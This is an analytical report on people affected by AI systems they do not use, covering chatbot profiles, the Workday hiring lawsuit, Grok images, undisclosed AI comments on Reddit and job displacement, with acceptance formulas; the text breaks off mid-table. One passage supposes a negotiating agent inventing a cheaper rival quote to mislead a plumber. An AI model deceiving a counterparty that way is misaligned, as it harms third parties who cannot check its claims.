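# Affected non-users and the all-affected principle in decisions about AI values

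## Background: value choices, acceptance and rightful authority

AI chatbots answer many requests about people who take no part in the conversation. Suppose a user types in the full name of a former colleague, a man with no public role, and asks for a frank account of what he is like, whether people can rely on him and what has gone wrong in his life. The chatbot may be able to draw on old messages the user has pasted in, on web searches, and on what its underlying model learned from text that people have written about one another. The *Model training notice* from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes a tool that collects content from publicly accessible web pages. The user wants candour, but the colleague might want nothing written at all, or might want the chance to give his side.

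Whatever the chatbot does next favours somebody. A full profile helps the user but harms the colleague. A refusal protects the colleague but withholds information the user may need, perhaps because they are about to lend him money or are afraid of him. Summarising only his professional record is a compromise, but somebody still had to decide how to balance the two interests. The user is also better placed to object, because they can rephrase, complain or switch to a rival product, while the colleague will probably never learn that anyone asked.

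A value choice is a decision about how an AI system should weigh competing interests or norms, such as a user's request against the privacy of a person named in it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) grants that what it means for the company's models to be helpful and safe comes from "inherently value-laden decision-making", and that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make, so a more intelligent model would not remove the need to choose.

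### Who settles the conflict, and when

The developer, meaning the organisation that builds an AI model and sets its general behaviour, settled most of this conflict before the user typed anything. It wrote rules and trained the model to follow them.

The rule closest to the case appears in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version requires a model to refuse requests for private or sensitive details about a person, even if the details are on the web. OpenAI gives this rule its highest level of authority, "root", so neither business customers nor users can switch it off. In the worked examples, a model should give a user the office number of the mayor of Toronto but not her personal mobile number. It should also provide a list of estate agents in Plano, Texas, but not a list of a firm's employees with their home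 addresses.

All of these examples concern contact details and identifiers, and a frank profile is a harder case. OpenAI says that whether information is private depends partly on context, so the rule guides the model's answer about the colleague without settling it. A neighbouring rule, against gratuitous abuse or harassment of individuals, is weaker because a user can lift it with an explicit instruction, provided no other principle prevents this. The colleague has no comparable power to reinstate it. OpenAI's example is harmless enough (a short, balding professor asks the model to make fun of him), but the wording covers individuals in general.

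Anthropic handles the same conflict more by judgement than by rule. *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes people whose instructions Claude should follow, including users, from third parties, whose interests it should only take into account. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but will not break the safety codes that protect other people. Its list of values that may conflict, which is in no particular order, includes both the right to access information and individual privacy. It names looking up personal information as a topic that needs delicacy, but also warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. Claude should therefore consider the colleague's interests without taking instructions from him, but the constitution doesn't specify how to weigh his privacy against the user's curiosity.

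Anthropic says explicitly that such answers work as policies. It suggests imagining a thousand different users sending the same message and asking which response would be best across all of them. In the case of the profile, the developer is therefore also choosing for a thousand absent colleagues. The exercise covers the harm that a malicious or careless user might do to them, but it does not require finding out what they would want.

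These texts matter because they feed into training. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that Anthropic uses its document directly in training, including to produce synthetic data (training text that a model generates) and to rank possible responses. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* says that the company trains its models to decline certain requests for data about individuals even when the data are public. But OpenAI admits that its released models do not yet fully match its written rules. Training can lag behind a change in the text or teach something the text forbids, and it can never cover every situation. "Settled in advance" is therefore a little too strong for the colleague's case. The developer settles a strong tendency, but the model may still behave in ways that surprise the people who trained it, and the colleague has no more influence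 over that behavior than over the rules.

Other organisations can adjust the result. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system for a task, such as an employer that screens job applicants with it. A firm that offers background checks might build its product on another company's model and give that model instructions, within the limits the developer allows. Anthropic calls these customers "operators" and OpenAI calls them "developers", but in this report "developer" always means the maker of the model.

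A user is a person who chooses to operate an AI system for their own purpose. Anthropic uses the term more broadly, for anyone who converses with Claude, whether or not they had a choice. The former colleague fits none of these roles. He is an affected non-user, meaning a person who did not choose to operate an AI system but whose interests it significantly affects. People whom a system screens, persuades or displaces from work can also be affected non-users.

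### Two senses of legitimacy

If everyone who heard about OpenAI's privacy rule thought it was good, would OpenAI have the right to set it? That depends on which of two meanings of "legitimacy" is used.

An authority has sociological legitimacy when people believe it is rightful. The idea goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that, for Weber, a regime is legitimate when its participants hold certain beliefs about it. They may believe in it because it has lasted, because they have faith in its leaders, or because they trust the legality of its rules. His definition does not require the belief to be correct. Weber thought the belief worth studying because it holds a social order together more firmly than self-interest or habit does.

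An authority is normatively legitimate if it is rightful, whatever people believe. Some philosophers focus on what justifies the use of coercive power, while others focus on how anyone comes to have a right to rule. On any such account, an authority can be legitimate in one sense but not the other, since people can revere a ruler who has no right to rule or distrust a court that has the right to judge. Many philosophers also recognise de facto authority, which claims a right to rule and meets with enough acquiescence to be effective, though this does not make it rightful.

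The political theorist David Beetham objected that Weber's definition covers people's beliefs about whether a particular authority is legitimate but omits their beliefs about what would justify one. On Beetham's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is a stricter test than whether they approve of it. The same entry cites Tommie Shelby's point that political institutions often lack legitimacy from the standpoint of oppressed minorities, who rightly see the social order as unjust. Average belief in an authority's legitimacy can therefore be high even when the people it harms don't share that belief.

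Philosophers worked these ideas out mainly for states. The *Legitimacy* entry in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy extends the concept to all forms of governance, including international agencies and local municipalities. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that it also applies to software companies, a less obvious case. He points out that AI systems already rank speech and filter applicants, and that the firms behind the leading models write "constitutions" that shape what people across the world can say and find out. He uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, meaning that people subject to a power widely believe its holder exercises it rightfully.

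He mainly argues that usefulness does not amount to authorisation, using social media as evidence. The platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should set the conditions of online speech. Abiri concludes that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown crisis of legitimacy. This is an argument from precedent, and attitudes to chatbots may develop differently, but the precedent does show that a service can be popular while its authority is contested.

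Acceptance is the attitude of regarding a value choice, or the authority of those who made it, as rightful or at least tolerable. The bar is deliberately low, so someone who grumbles about a privacy rule but finds it bearable still accepts it. Acceptance differs from use, which is behaviour, and from silence, which may only mean that a person has never heard of the rule.

The definition also covers acceptance of two different things, a rule and the rule-maker's right to set it, and people can accept one without the other. The colleague might be glad of OpenAI's privacy rule and still think that no company should decide such matters for the world. Another person might dislike the rule but concede that OpenAI is entitled to set it. Abiri sees a similar split in Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what to remove from its platforms. He thinks such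 procedures can make people more willing to accept how Meta moderates content, but do not justify Meta having that power in the first place.

### From use to authority

With these terms in place, it is possible to write out an inference that often stays half-spoken when AI companies or their supporters point to the popularity of their products:

1. Many people use the system.
2. So the public accepts its values.
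3. So those who set the values do so rightfully.

This inference is a reconstruction, and it would be unfair to attribute all of it to any particular company. Where full neutrality between moral views is impossible or undesirable, Anthropic, for example, aims for value judgements that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders" can feel reasonably comfortable with. A count of users could not show that it had met this aim, since the colleague is surely a relevant stakeholder in a decision about profiles of private people. The inference still deserves attention in its bare form because each step sounds like a modest extension of the one before.

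Affected non-users put the second line in doubt. The first can be true and carry no information about the colleague, who is part of the public but not a user. He may well accept the way the chatbot treats requests about him, or he may be appalled by it. A rise in the number of users does not help to decide which, and it probably makes the problem larger, since new users bring new names to ask about. The claim about the public might be correct, but the evidence for it comes only from the part of the public that gets the answers.

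If the developer's authority is supposed to rest on public acceptance, and we don't know whether a large part of the public accepts its value choices, then we also don't know whether the developer has that authority.

Inferring rightfulness from acceptance has a separate weakness, which would remain even if every affected person approved. Moving from sociological to normative legitimacy requires a further premise, that acceptance confers a right or is at least good evidence of one. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives a general reason for caution. He asks which principles developers should encode in AI and who has the right to decide, and he holds that nobody can infer the answer from what people do or already believe, because people can be mistaken. He looks instead for fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection,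 so their attitudes still matter, but the view of an existing majority does not settle the question.

A defender of the developers could drop the appeal to acceptance, since some theories of authority do not require it. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, holds that an authority is normally legitimate if people do better at acting on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by trying to work things out for themselves. A developer might claim to pass a test of this sort, perhaps because its privacy rule protects people better than each user's own judgement would. Developers may therefore still have the right to set values, but wide use has not established it, and the argument needs another foundation. Raz's theory is hard to apply here because his test concerns people to whom an authority issues directives, and the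 colleague receives none, since he is only the person the profile describes.

One well-known answer to what the colleague might be owed is the all-affected principle, under which people affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Theorists formulate the principle in several ways, but on its face it covers him, and it makes no exception for people who never signed up.

It also leaves two questions open. The first is whether the principle requires anyone to count the colleague's attitudes. Influence over a decision can range from having somebody review one's interests to holding a vote or a veto, and a developer might argue that it owes him careful protection but need not ask his opinion. If his acceptance or rejection does matter, the second question is how somebody would find out what it is, since he does not know that the profile exists.

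## People affected by AI systems they do not use

A former colleague whom a chatbot profiles is one kind of affected non-user. An AI system can also score a stranger's job application, argue with a stranger on a forum, or cheaply do work that a stranger used to sell. The developer's value choices play a different part in each case. If no value choice open to the developer would have changed a person's situation, asking that person about the developer's values does not address what hurt them.

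### Who belongs to the group

Read literally, the definition of an affected non-user includes an insurance clerk whose manager tells her to draft letters with a chatbot, because she did not choose to use it. But she operates it, so she is an unwilling user. She sees what it writes and can rephrase a request that goes wrong, and her employer, which pays for the tool, may listen if she complains. Her daily use is poor evidence that she approves of the chatbot, but she knows far more about how it behaves than the colleague does.

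A man who types a question into a search engine may read a summary above the links without realising that a language model wrote it. He is an unwitting user, because the system answered a question he asked for his own purposes. The answer can still serve him badly, for instance if it is wrong about a medicine.

People who merely have an opinion about AI are not in this group either. A retired teacher may think chatbots are ruining her grandchildren's writing. Her opinion may count for other reasons, perhaps because she votes in a country that regulates AI, but holding it does not make her affected.

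Affected non-users are people who are not using an AI system on a given occasion but whose interests it significantly affects. Effects on someone's livelihood, reputation or safety are significant, while mild annoyance at an AI-written advertisement is not. People will reasonably disagree about cases in between.

The words "on the occasion in question" are there because the same person can be a user and an affected non-user on the same day. A job applicant might polish her CV with one company's chatbot and then send it to an employer that scores it with another company's software. A man who types his own name into a chatbot is a user in that conversation, but an affected non-user whenever someone else asks it about him. Being an affected non-user is a relation to a particular system, so a survey that sorts people into users and non-users will misclassify many of them.

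This category is narrower than those that writers on AI ethics often use. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue that AI assistants must respond appropriately to the competing claims of users, developers and society, which includes the retired teacher. They also want designers to keep non-users in mind, but they make that point in discussing access to the technology, where the concern is partly about people who miss out on its benefits.

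One can test whether a value choice caused an effect by imagining a different choice, with everything else unchanged, and asking whether the person would have fared differently. The answer is often only "probably". It also depends on what counts as faring differently, which is now disputed in the best-documented case of AI screening.

### Screened: Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has a finance degree and suffers from anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's personnel software and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination. No court has yet decided whether he is right, so the public record consists mostly of allegations, denials and a judge's view of what the allegations would amount to if true.

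Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco set out in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) how Mobley says he encountered the system. He would see an advertisement on a site such as LinkedIn and follow a link to a Workday platform on the employer's website, where he created a username and password and submitted his CV. Many of the jobs also required a Workday-branded assessment or a personality test. He says he once applied for a customer service job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. A recruiter probably did not read his CV at that hour, but the speed does not show what kind of automation was used, because a fixed rule that the employer wrote could have rejected him just as fast as a trained model.

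Mobley was a user of Workday in the everyday sense, since he had a login, and a count of Workday's accounts would include him. But he only operated the application form. Only the employers could run the scoring software on what he entered, so he was an affected non-user of the AI.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match. It extracts skills from the job posting and the application, determines how closely they match, and reports the result to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" (or as pending or impossible to score). Two more features, Spotlight and Fetch, are now in dispute. According to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of Workday's latest court filings by the small news site Bot Mutiny, Spotlight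 measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch finds past applicants recruiters might want to consider.

#### The choice in dispute

Any such score involves a decision about how to weigh the employer's interest in a quick shortlist against the applicant's interest in a fair hearing. For example, an employer may see an unbroken work history as a sign of reliability, but some people have gaps because they were ill. One plaintiff claims that Workday discriminated against her over asthma and past cancer. The trade publication HR Dive reports that she links her rejections to screening based on medical leave and on patterns of treatment and recovery.

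Lin allowed a claim of this kind to proceed in June 2026, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. Workday told reporters that the claims are false, and that its tools judge applicants by their qualifications for the job and do not consider disability, age, race or other protected traits. This denial doesn't fully answer the objection, because a tool could fit Workday's description and still put people who have been ill at a disadvantage. A gap in a CV is not itself a protected trait, and someone could describe continuous experience as a job qualification. The plaintiffs have not yet proved that Workday's tools do this.

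A similar question is what a model should learn from. Lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, say the plaintiffs' theory is that the products rely on historical hiring data and apply common screening logic across employers. If past recruiters preferred younger people, a model trained to find candidates like those they hired could reproduce that preference even without access to dates of birth. A developer can correct for this or treat past hiring as the best available guide to what employers want.

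#### Developer or deployer

In this report's terms, Workday is the developer and the employers are deployers. Workday's defence relies heavily on this division. The company says customers can "enable, disable, use, or ignore" the features of its recruiting product, including the AI ones. A spokesperson also said in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that customers keep full control of their hiring.

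Lin has usefully distinguished software that only applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision. If an employer sorted applicants by age in Excel and refused to interview anyone above a cutoff, nobody would blame Excel. Likewise, if an employer used Workday's platform to apply only criteria it had selected itself, Lin would not hold Workday liable as the employer's agent. The value choice would be entirely the deployer's. But Mobley alleges that Workday's software takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. In that case the developer has made at least some of the choice, and Lin ruled in 2024 that the law could treat Workday as an agent of the employers that had handed it part of their traditional hiring work. She found that Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday intended the tools to discriminate, so the remaining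 theory concerns their effects.

The spreadsheet comparison works well for the extremes, but some tools fall in between. The plaintiffs allege that one product, the Workday Assessment Connector, learns from an employer's existing staff and can pick up that the employer disfavours certain groups. If so, the employer would supply the bias and the developer would have chosen a method that copies it, so it would be odd to say that only one of them made the value choice. Workday's lawyers told the court that the Connector is only a bridge to other companies' AI features, though they offered no evidence for this at the time.

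HR Dive reports that Workday did not challenge the assertion that it "designed, developed, maintained, and controlled" its AI tools from its California headquarters. An employer that can switch a feature on can't necessarily inspect or change what earns a "low". If the plaintiffs' account is roughly right, it is likely that the developer decides what a good match is, the employer decides whether to ask for the score, and a recruiter decides how much weight to give it.

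#### Would another choice have changed the outcome?

According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from the nearly 500 that had not. This is, in principle, the right kind of comparison, because if the same people fail just as often with the AI switched off, the AI is probably not the reason.

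The comparison is weaker than it looks, however. These applicants say that almost every employer rejected them, so a difference between the two groups of employers would be hard to see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an applicant has a 4% chance of an interview where the AI is off and a 2% chance where it is on. Applying once to each of the 112 employers would then yield four or five interviews if the AI were off everywhere, and about two if it were on everywhere. Almost all the applications would be rejected in both cases, even though the tool halved the applicant's chances. The employers that enabled the features may also differ from the others in size or in the jobs they offer.

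Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Bot Mutiny did not review the plaintiffs' motion, so this is Workday's account of their evidence. Even so, the public evidence that the software made a difference to particular people is weak at present.

The law asks for somewhat less than that. Mobley's age claim is one of disparate impact, meaning that a practice falls significantly harder on a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. He has to show the disparity, identify the practice behind it and show that the practice caused it, but he can do this with statistics about the whole group. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also held that applicants who want an order to stop the practice need not show that they would have got the job. Their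 injury is that they could not compete on an equal footing. (To win damages, their qualifications could matter.)

This approach also makes sense for screening outside the courtroom. A tool that marks applicants down for gaps in their work history worsens the position of an applicant who has one, even if a better-qualified rival would have been chosen anyway. A different value choice would have changed her score and her chance, though it might not have changed the result.

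#### Where the case stands

The lawsuit remains undecided. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective claim for applicants aged 40 and over, which allowed the lawyers to notify people who might want to join. More than 15,000 have joined. The plaintiffs have since asked to represent much larger classes. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed that request, saying that the classes would include millions of applicants, and asked Lin to break up the age group as well. She is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

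Workday argues that "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the case. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* also reports Workday's claim that most of its customers have never used the skills-matching feature. Workday may well be right, and if so, many of the 15,000 are not affected non-users of these tools. But the applicants are in a poor position to know. Workday told the court in 2025 that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, can identify the score an applicant received. As an applicant, Mobley could not have looked up either.

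### Described: false statements and sexualised images

When an employer uses software to screen job applicants, the employer makes a decision before the software's output harms anyone. When a chatbot writes about someone, the text itself may harm them, and fewer people need to make a further decision before it does.

The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, about false statements that ChatGPT had produced about him. Language models generate likely continuations of text, and where they have little information about a private person, they can make up plausible details. The falsehoods could therefore arise without anyone at OpenAI deciding that its model should produce them, so it would be strange to call the falsehoods themselves a value choice.

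A developer makes the value choice earlier, when deciding how a model should respond to a question about a private individual it has little information about. The developer could train the model to decline, allow it to answer only from sources it finds, or let it answer freely under a general warning that chatbots make mistakes. Declining would prevent false statements in reply to such questions. Relying on sources would prevent many of them, but not when the sources are wrong or describe someone else with the same name. The warning protects the person described least, because it leaves the checking to a reader who may not do it.

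As with the former colleague, a refusal can leave the user worse off, but here the profile may also be invented. A rule about private details, such as the one in OpenAI's Model Spec, does not fully address this risk, because an invented accusation can damage someone's reputation without revealing any private fact.

Holmen's case involves both an error and a value choice. The developer controls the model's accuracy and its rules, and either a more accurate model or a more cautious rule would have helped him on its own.

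A more straightforward case is the sexualised images of real people that users made in early 2026 with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The model was producing the sort of picture that people had asked for, not getting a fact wrong. The issue was whether the system should give a user a sexualised picture of an identifiable person or refuse for that person's sake.

A firm refusal would have stopped people from making those pictures with Grok. Some of them would have turned to other software, so one developer's refusal could not have protected everyone, but a person who makes such an image on a whim is probably less likely to look for a specialised program. The refusal would also have had little effect on legitimate users, because a good reason for sexualising a stranger's photograph without consent is much harder to think of than one for asking what a former colleague is like.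 Deployers also matter, since they decide how easily such images spread on their platforms, but the developer's choice comes first because it determines whether the model produces the images at all.

### Persuaded: undisclosed comments on Reddit

Members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In an experiment, researchers at the University of Zurich posted comments there without disclosing that an AI had written them. The researchers were deployers, and the forum members who read or answered the comments were affected non-users, because they had no reason to think they were dealing with an AI system.

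Members of that forum could reasonably object that they had agreed to argue with other people, not to take part in an experiment. A member who changed none of her opinions would have the same objection. They could hardly complain about having their minds changed, since people go to the forum for that.

The most important value choice was the concealment, and the researchers made it. A developer can train a model not to claim to be human, but a persuasive comment need not contain that claim. A request for 200 words against rent control looks the same whether the text is for a school essay, a post labelled as AI-written or one passed off as human. Developers can also forbid undisclosed posting in their terms of use and train models to refuse suspicious requests, such as one for a batch of moving personal stories from invented people. These measures would catch some deployers but miss careful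 ones.

If the researchers had labelled the comments, they would have removed the deception completely, but it is less clear that they would have changed how many people the comments persuaded. Some readers would have skipped a labelled comment, but a good argument doesn't get worse when the reader learns where it came from. Whether the value choice "caused the effect" therefore depends on whether the effect is the change of mind or the deception.

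The forum is an easy case for the definition because the members did not know, but political campaigns raise a harder one. Suppose a candidate's website offers a clearly labelled chatbot, and a voter opens it to ask what would happen to her pension. She is a user because she has chosen to operate the system for a purpose of her own. This is true even though the campaign pays for the bot and hopes to win her vote with it, just as people who visit a shop's website are users even though the shop wants something from them.

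Suppose the bot messages her first, and she reads the message without replying. She has not chosen to operate an AI system, so she is an affected non-user if the message affects her significantly, for instance by misleading her about where to vote. She becomes a user once she starts asking it questions about her pension, knowing that it is a bot. If she replies because she thinks it is a volunteer, she remains a non-user, since she can't have chosen to operate an AI system that she believes to be a person.

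She is treated differently from the man who reads a search summary without recognising it because he set out to operate a machine and was mistaken only about what was inside it, whereas she thought she was talking to a person. Anthropic's broader usage, in which anyone who converses with Claude is a user, would count her as one whenever she replies. That may suit a company that has to decide whose messages its model should respond to, but research into whether non-users accept a system's values would then leave out the people on r/changemyview.

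### Contacted by somebody else's agent

Assistants that act for their users are another hard case for the definition. Gabriel and colleagues define advanced AI assistants as artificial agents that plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with that user's expectations. Those actions will often directly affect other people.

Suppose a homeowner tells her AI agent to get a bathroom refitted for as little as possible. The agent asks five plumbers for quotes and haggles. One plumber writes back several times, and the agent answers his questions about the pipes. He is conversing with an AI system, and he has his own purpose in doing so, which is to get the work. But he did not choose to operate the agent. It approached him on the homeowner's instructions, and it is supposed to pursue her interests. He is dealing with it as he would with a customer's brother who had offered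 to negotiate for her.

The plumber is therefore an affected non-user if the effect on him is significant. A single lost quote probably isn't significant, but the effect could be if most of his customers used agents to bargain with him. If he uses an agent to respond, he becomes a user of that agent but remains an affected non-user of theirs.

This example also shows why conversation with an AI system is a bad test of who counts as a user. The contact that the colleague, the applicant and the plumber have with the system ranges from none to a long correspondence, but in each case somebody else is using it.

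Choices about the agent's values would affect the plumber quite directly. They include whether the agent may invent a cheaper rival quote to bring his price down, whether it should tell him that it is an AI, and whether it should point out an arithmetic mistake that costs him £500. The homeowner can give instructions on some of these matters, but the developer decides which instructions the agent will follow and how it behaves when she gives none. A rule against inventing quotes could get the plumber a higher price for the same job. Gabriel and colleagues hold that the principles for such behaviour should come from fair deliberation at the level of society, which would include plumbers as well as homeowners.

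### Displaced: work, price and deployment

AI can also harm people without scoring them, describing them or messaging them. An illustrator may lose work because a café owner who used to pay for drawings now makes them with an image model. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, treat this kind of displacement as an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. They point out that the workers whom AI replaces are usually not the people who profit from it.

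It is uncertain how many workers AI has already displaced. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have reported weaker employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but other economists doubt that AI is the main reason. Hiring also depends on interest rates and on how many people firms hired in earlier years, so a fall in employment in an exposed occupation does not by itself show that AI caused it. Which decisions would be responsible for displacement can be considered separately from how many jobs are at stake.

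In creative work, an obvious value choice is whether a developer should train its image model to refuse requests for pictures in the style of a named living artist. Refusing would help artists who are famous enough for customers to ask for them by name. It would not help the illustrator, because the café owner only wanted a picture of a teapot, and he switched because the model's picture was almost free and good enough for a menu.

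The same goes for most other jobs. If a company plans to lay off its junior copywriters because a chatbot can draft product descriptions, giving the chatbot a stricter privacy rule or a franker tone would not save their jobs. A higher price for the chatbot might, as might a decision by the company to keep its staff and have them do more. That decision is the deployer's business choice and has little to do with how the model weighs competing norms.

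Faivre and Cen's account of the tax debate suggests the same. Economists have asked whether existing tax systems favour machines over human workers and so encourage firms to automate. Faivre and Cen also report Falk and Tsoukalas's argument that firms replace too many workers because those workers then have less money to spend, and no single firm bears the loss. Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation, which would make replacing workers more expensive but would not change the model's behaviour.

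In some cases, however, a change in a model's values could displace workers or protect them. Many people would be happy to have a chatbot review a tenancy agreement, and a developer has to decide whether its model should do so or send them to a lawyer. This value choice weighs the user's interest in cheap help against the risk of bad advice, and it affects how much work is left for lawyers. Caution in medicine could have a similar effect. Such rules are usually meant to keep users safe, and their effect on jobs is incidental.

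On this account, using people's work to train a model is not a value choice, though a critic might say this is too lenient on developers. Faivre and Cen describe artists and authors who object that companies trained models on their work without consent or payment, and who fear that the resulting systems will replace them. In one of the lawsuits Faivre and Cen cite, the authors' case against Anthropic, the court held that using books for training was fair use. Developers did choose to use the work, and that choice involved a conflict of interests. But it concerned how a company should treat its suppliers, or people who say they ought to have been its suppliers, and did not settle how the system should weigh interests when people use it. If "value choice" covered everything a developer does, accepting a model's values would mean approving of the whole business, and no claim about the model's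 values should have to establish that much.

AI can raise people's electricity bills whether or not they use it, and this effect has little to do with a model's values. Faivre and Cen report that the utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect an increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of rising demand from data centres. These customers don't fit any of the four relations, and no rule about privacy or honesty would lower their bills. Ohio's regulator instead set a tariff that requires large data centres to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less.

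Faivre and Cen think taxation may be a poor remedy for violations of rights, such as loss of privacy and discrimination. The cases here fit that view. Displacement usually results from price and from what deployers do with a cheap substitute for labour, so measures that change prices can address it. Harmful descriptions depend most directly on a model's values, because the developer's rules and training largely determine what the model writes or draws. The harms of screening and persuasion depend heavily on whether a deployer uses the system and whether the deployer tells people.

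A developer that claims that the public accepts its model's values therefore has most reason to care what the people the model describes think of those values. The illustrator, by contrast, could approve of every rule in OpenAI's Model Spec and still wish the café owner had never heard of image models.

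## What use and non-use show about acceptance

A developer that wants to know what people think of its value choices will probably look first at its users, because it has data on them. It can count them, see how often they return and read their complaints. It has no comparable data on the people its model describes to others.

### What choosing a product reveals

If a man pays £150 for a petrol leaf blower and knows what he is buying, the purchase is good evidence that the blower is worth at least £150 to him, but not of how it affects the neighbours who have to listen to it on Saturdays. They may loathe it or barely notice, and unless he cares about them or has to compensate them, he would buy it in either case. Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people value from what they choose, and the inference only covers effects that the chooser takes into account.

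A user who renews a chatbot subscription likewise shows that the answers are worth more to her than the price and the effort. If one of those answers is a damaging profile of a former colleague, the damage is an externality that falls on the colleague, and she may renew however bad it is.

Her renewal doesn't reveal much about her view of any particular rule, either. She chose a package that includes the model's speed, writing, price and how it treats strangers. She might prefer a stricter privacy rule and still stay because the rival with that rule writes worse code. Her choice shows that, on balance, the whole package benefits her more than the alternatives she had.

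Behaviour can also differ from what people want on reflection. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, distinguishes what people do from their preferences and values, and argues that clicks and views disproportionately record fast, emotional reactions. The paper is mainly about social media feeds. Typing a question to a chatbot usually takes more thought than pausing over a video, so the problem may be milder with chatbots.

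Another of her examples, the MusicLab experiment, applies more easily to chatbots. Researchers asked people to evaluate songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that were popular early attracted more listeners, the winners varied widely between identical settings, and quality predicted success poorly. People also pick a chatbot partly because others have picked it, so a large user base is weaker evidence of considered approval than the same number of independent choices would be.

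### The coverage gap

A developer could avoid most of these problems by asking its users whether they accept its value choices. The answers would still omit affected non-users, and it is possible to work out how much difference that makes.

Let *s* be the share of users among all the people a system affects. Let *U* be the proportion of users who accept a value choice and *N* the proportion of affected non-users who do. Acceptance among everyone affected, *T*, is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group:

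*T* = *s* × *U* + (1 − *s*) × *N*

The coverage gap is the difference between acceptance among the people measured, here *U*, and acceptance among all who are affected:

*U* − *T* = *U* − *sU* − (1 − *s*)*N* = (1 − *s*) × (*U* − *N*)

The gap between the views of surveyed users and those of everyone affected depends on how many affected people the survey left out and how much their views differ from users' views. If users and non-users agree, surveying only users does no harm.

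Suppose that users make up 40% of those affected, and that 75% of users and 35% of non-users accept a rule. (The acceptance figures here and in the examples that follow are invented.) Total acceptance is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 35% = 51%, an almost even split. The developer's survey of users would show 75%, which is 24 points too high.

The gap can also be negative. If a chatbot often refuses to discuss private individuals, users may be irritated while those individuals are relieved. If the two acceptance figures were swapped, the survey would show 35% acceptance when total acceptance was 59%. A developer that listened only to its users might then drop a rule that most affected people wanted to keep.

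As a product spreads, the gap between its users and the people it affects narrows if the new users were previously affected non-users, but it can widen if they bring in other people who were not affected before. Suppose a system has 40 users and affects 60 other people. It then gains 20 users whom it did not affect before, and each of them asks it about three new people. The system now has 60 users and 120 affected non-users, so users have fallen from 40% to a third of the people it affects.

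Usually nobody has measured *N*, so the formula gives only a range for *T*, from *sU* if no non-users accept the rule to *sU* + (1 − *s*) if they all do. If users are 49% of those affected and 80% of them accept, total acceptance could be anywhere from 39% to 90%. The range is 51 points wide because the 51% who are non-users have not been surveyed, and surveying more users would not narrow it. Even if every user accepted, total acceptance could be as low as 49%.

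These extremes are unlikely. A developer might reasonably assume that between 30% and 70% of non-users accept its rule, which would put total acceptance between roughly 55% and 75%. But the majority then depends on that assumption, so the developer needs some evidence for it.

The formula still simplifies by counting every affected person once, leaving aside whether people with more at stake should count for more. It also treats *s* as known. For chatbot profiles, nobody outside the company could estimate *s*, and even the company might struggle, because it would have to count the people users ask about.

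### A small gain for users and a large loss for others

Acceptance is a yes-or-no measure here, so it doesn't show how much a value choice helps or hurts anyone. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) offer a model that measures this in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They describe each person by a preference vector, a list of numbers for how much the person values each feature of a system's behaviour. An impact vector lists how much of each feature the system delivers across all its decisions. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the person's welfare. A welfare of zero is what the person would get from a system that chose between the available responses at random.

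Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first feature is candour about named people and the second is protection for them. The user's preferences are (3, 1), so she mostly wants candour but also values protection a little. Her former colleague, who isn't a user, has preferences (0, 4). Policy A is candid and has an impact of (1, −0.5). Policy B is more guarded and has an impact of (0.6, 0.5).

| | Policy A | Policy B |
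| --- | --- | --- |
| User (3, 1) | 3 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 2.5 | 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.3 |
| Non-user (0, 4) | 0 × 1 + 4 × (−0.5) = −2 | 0 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.5 = 2 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 4.3 |

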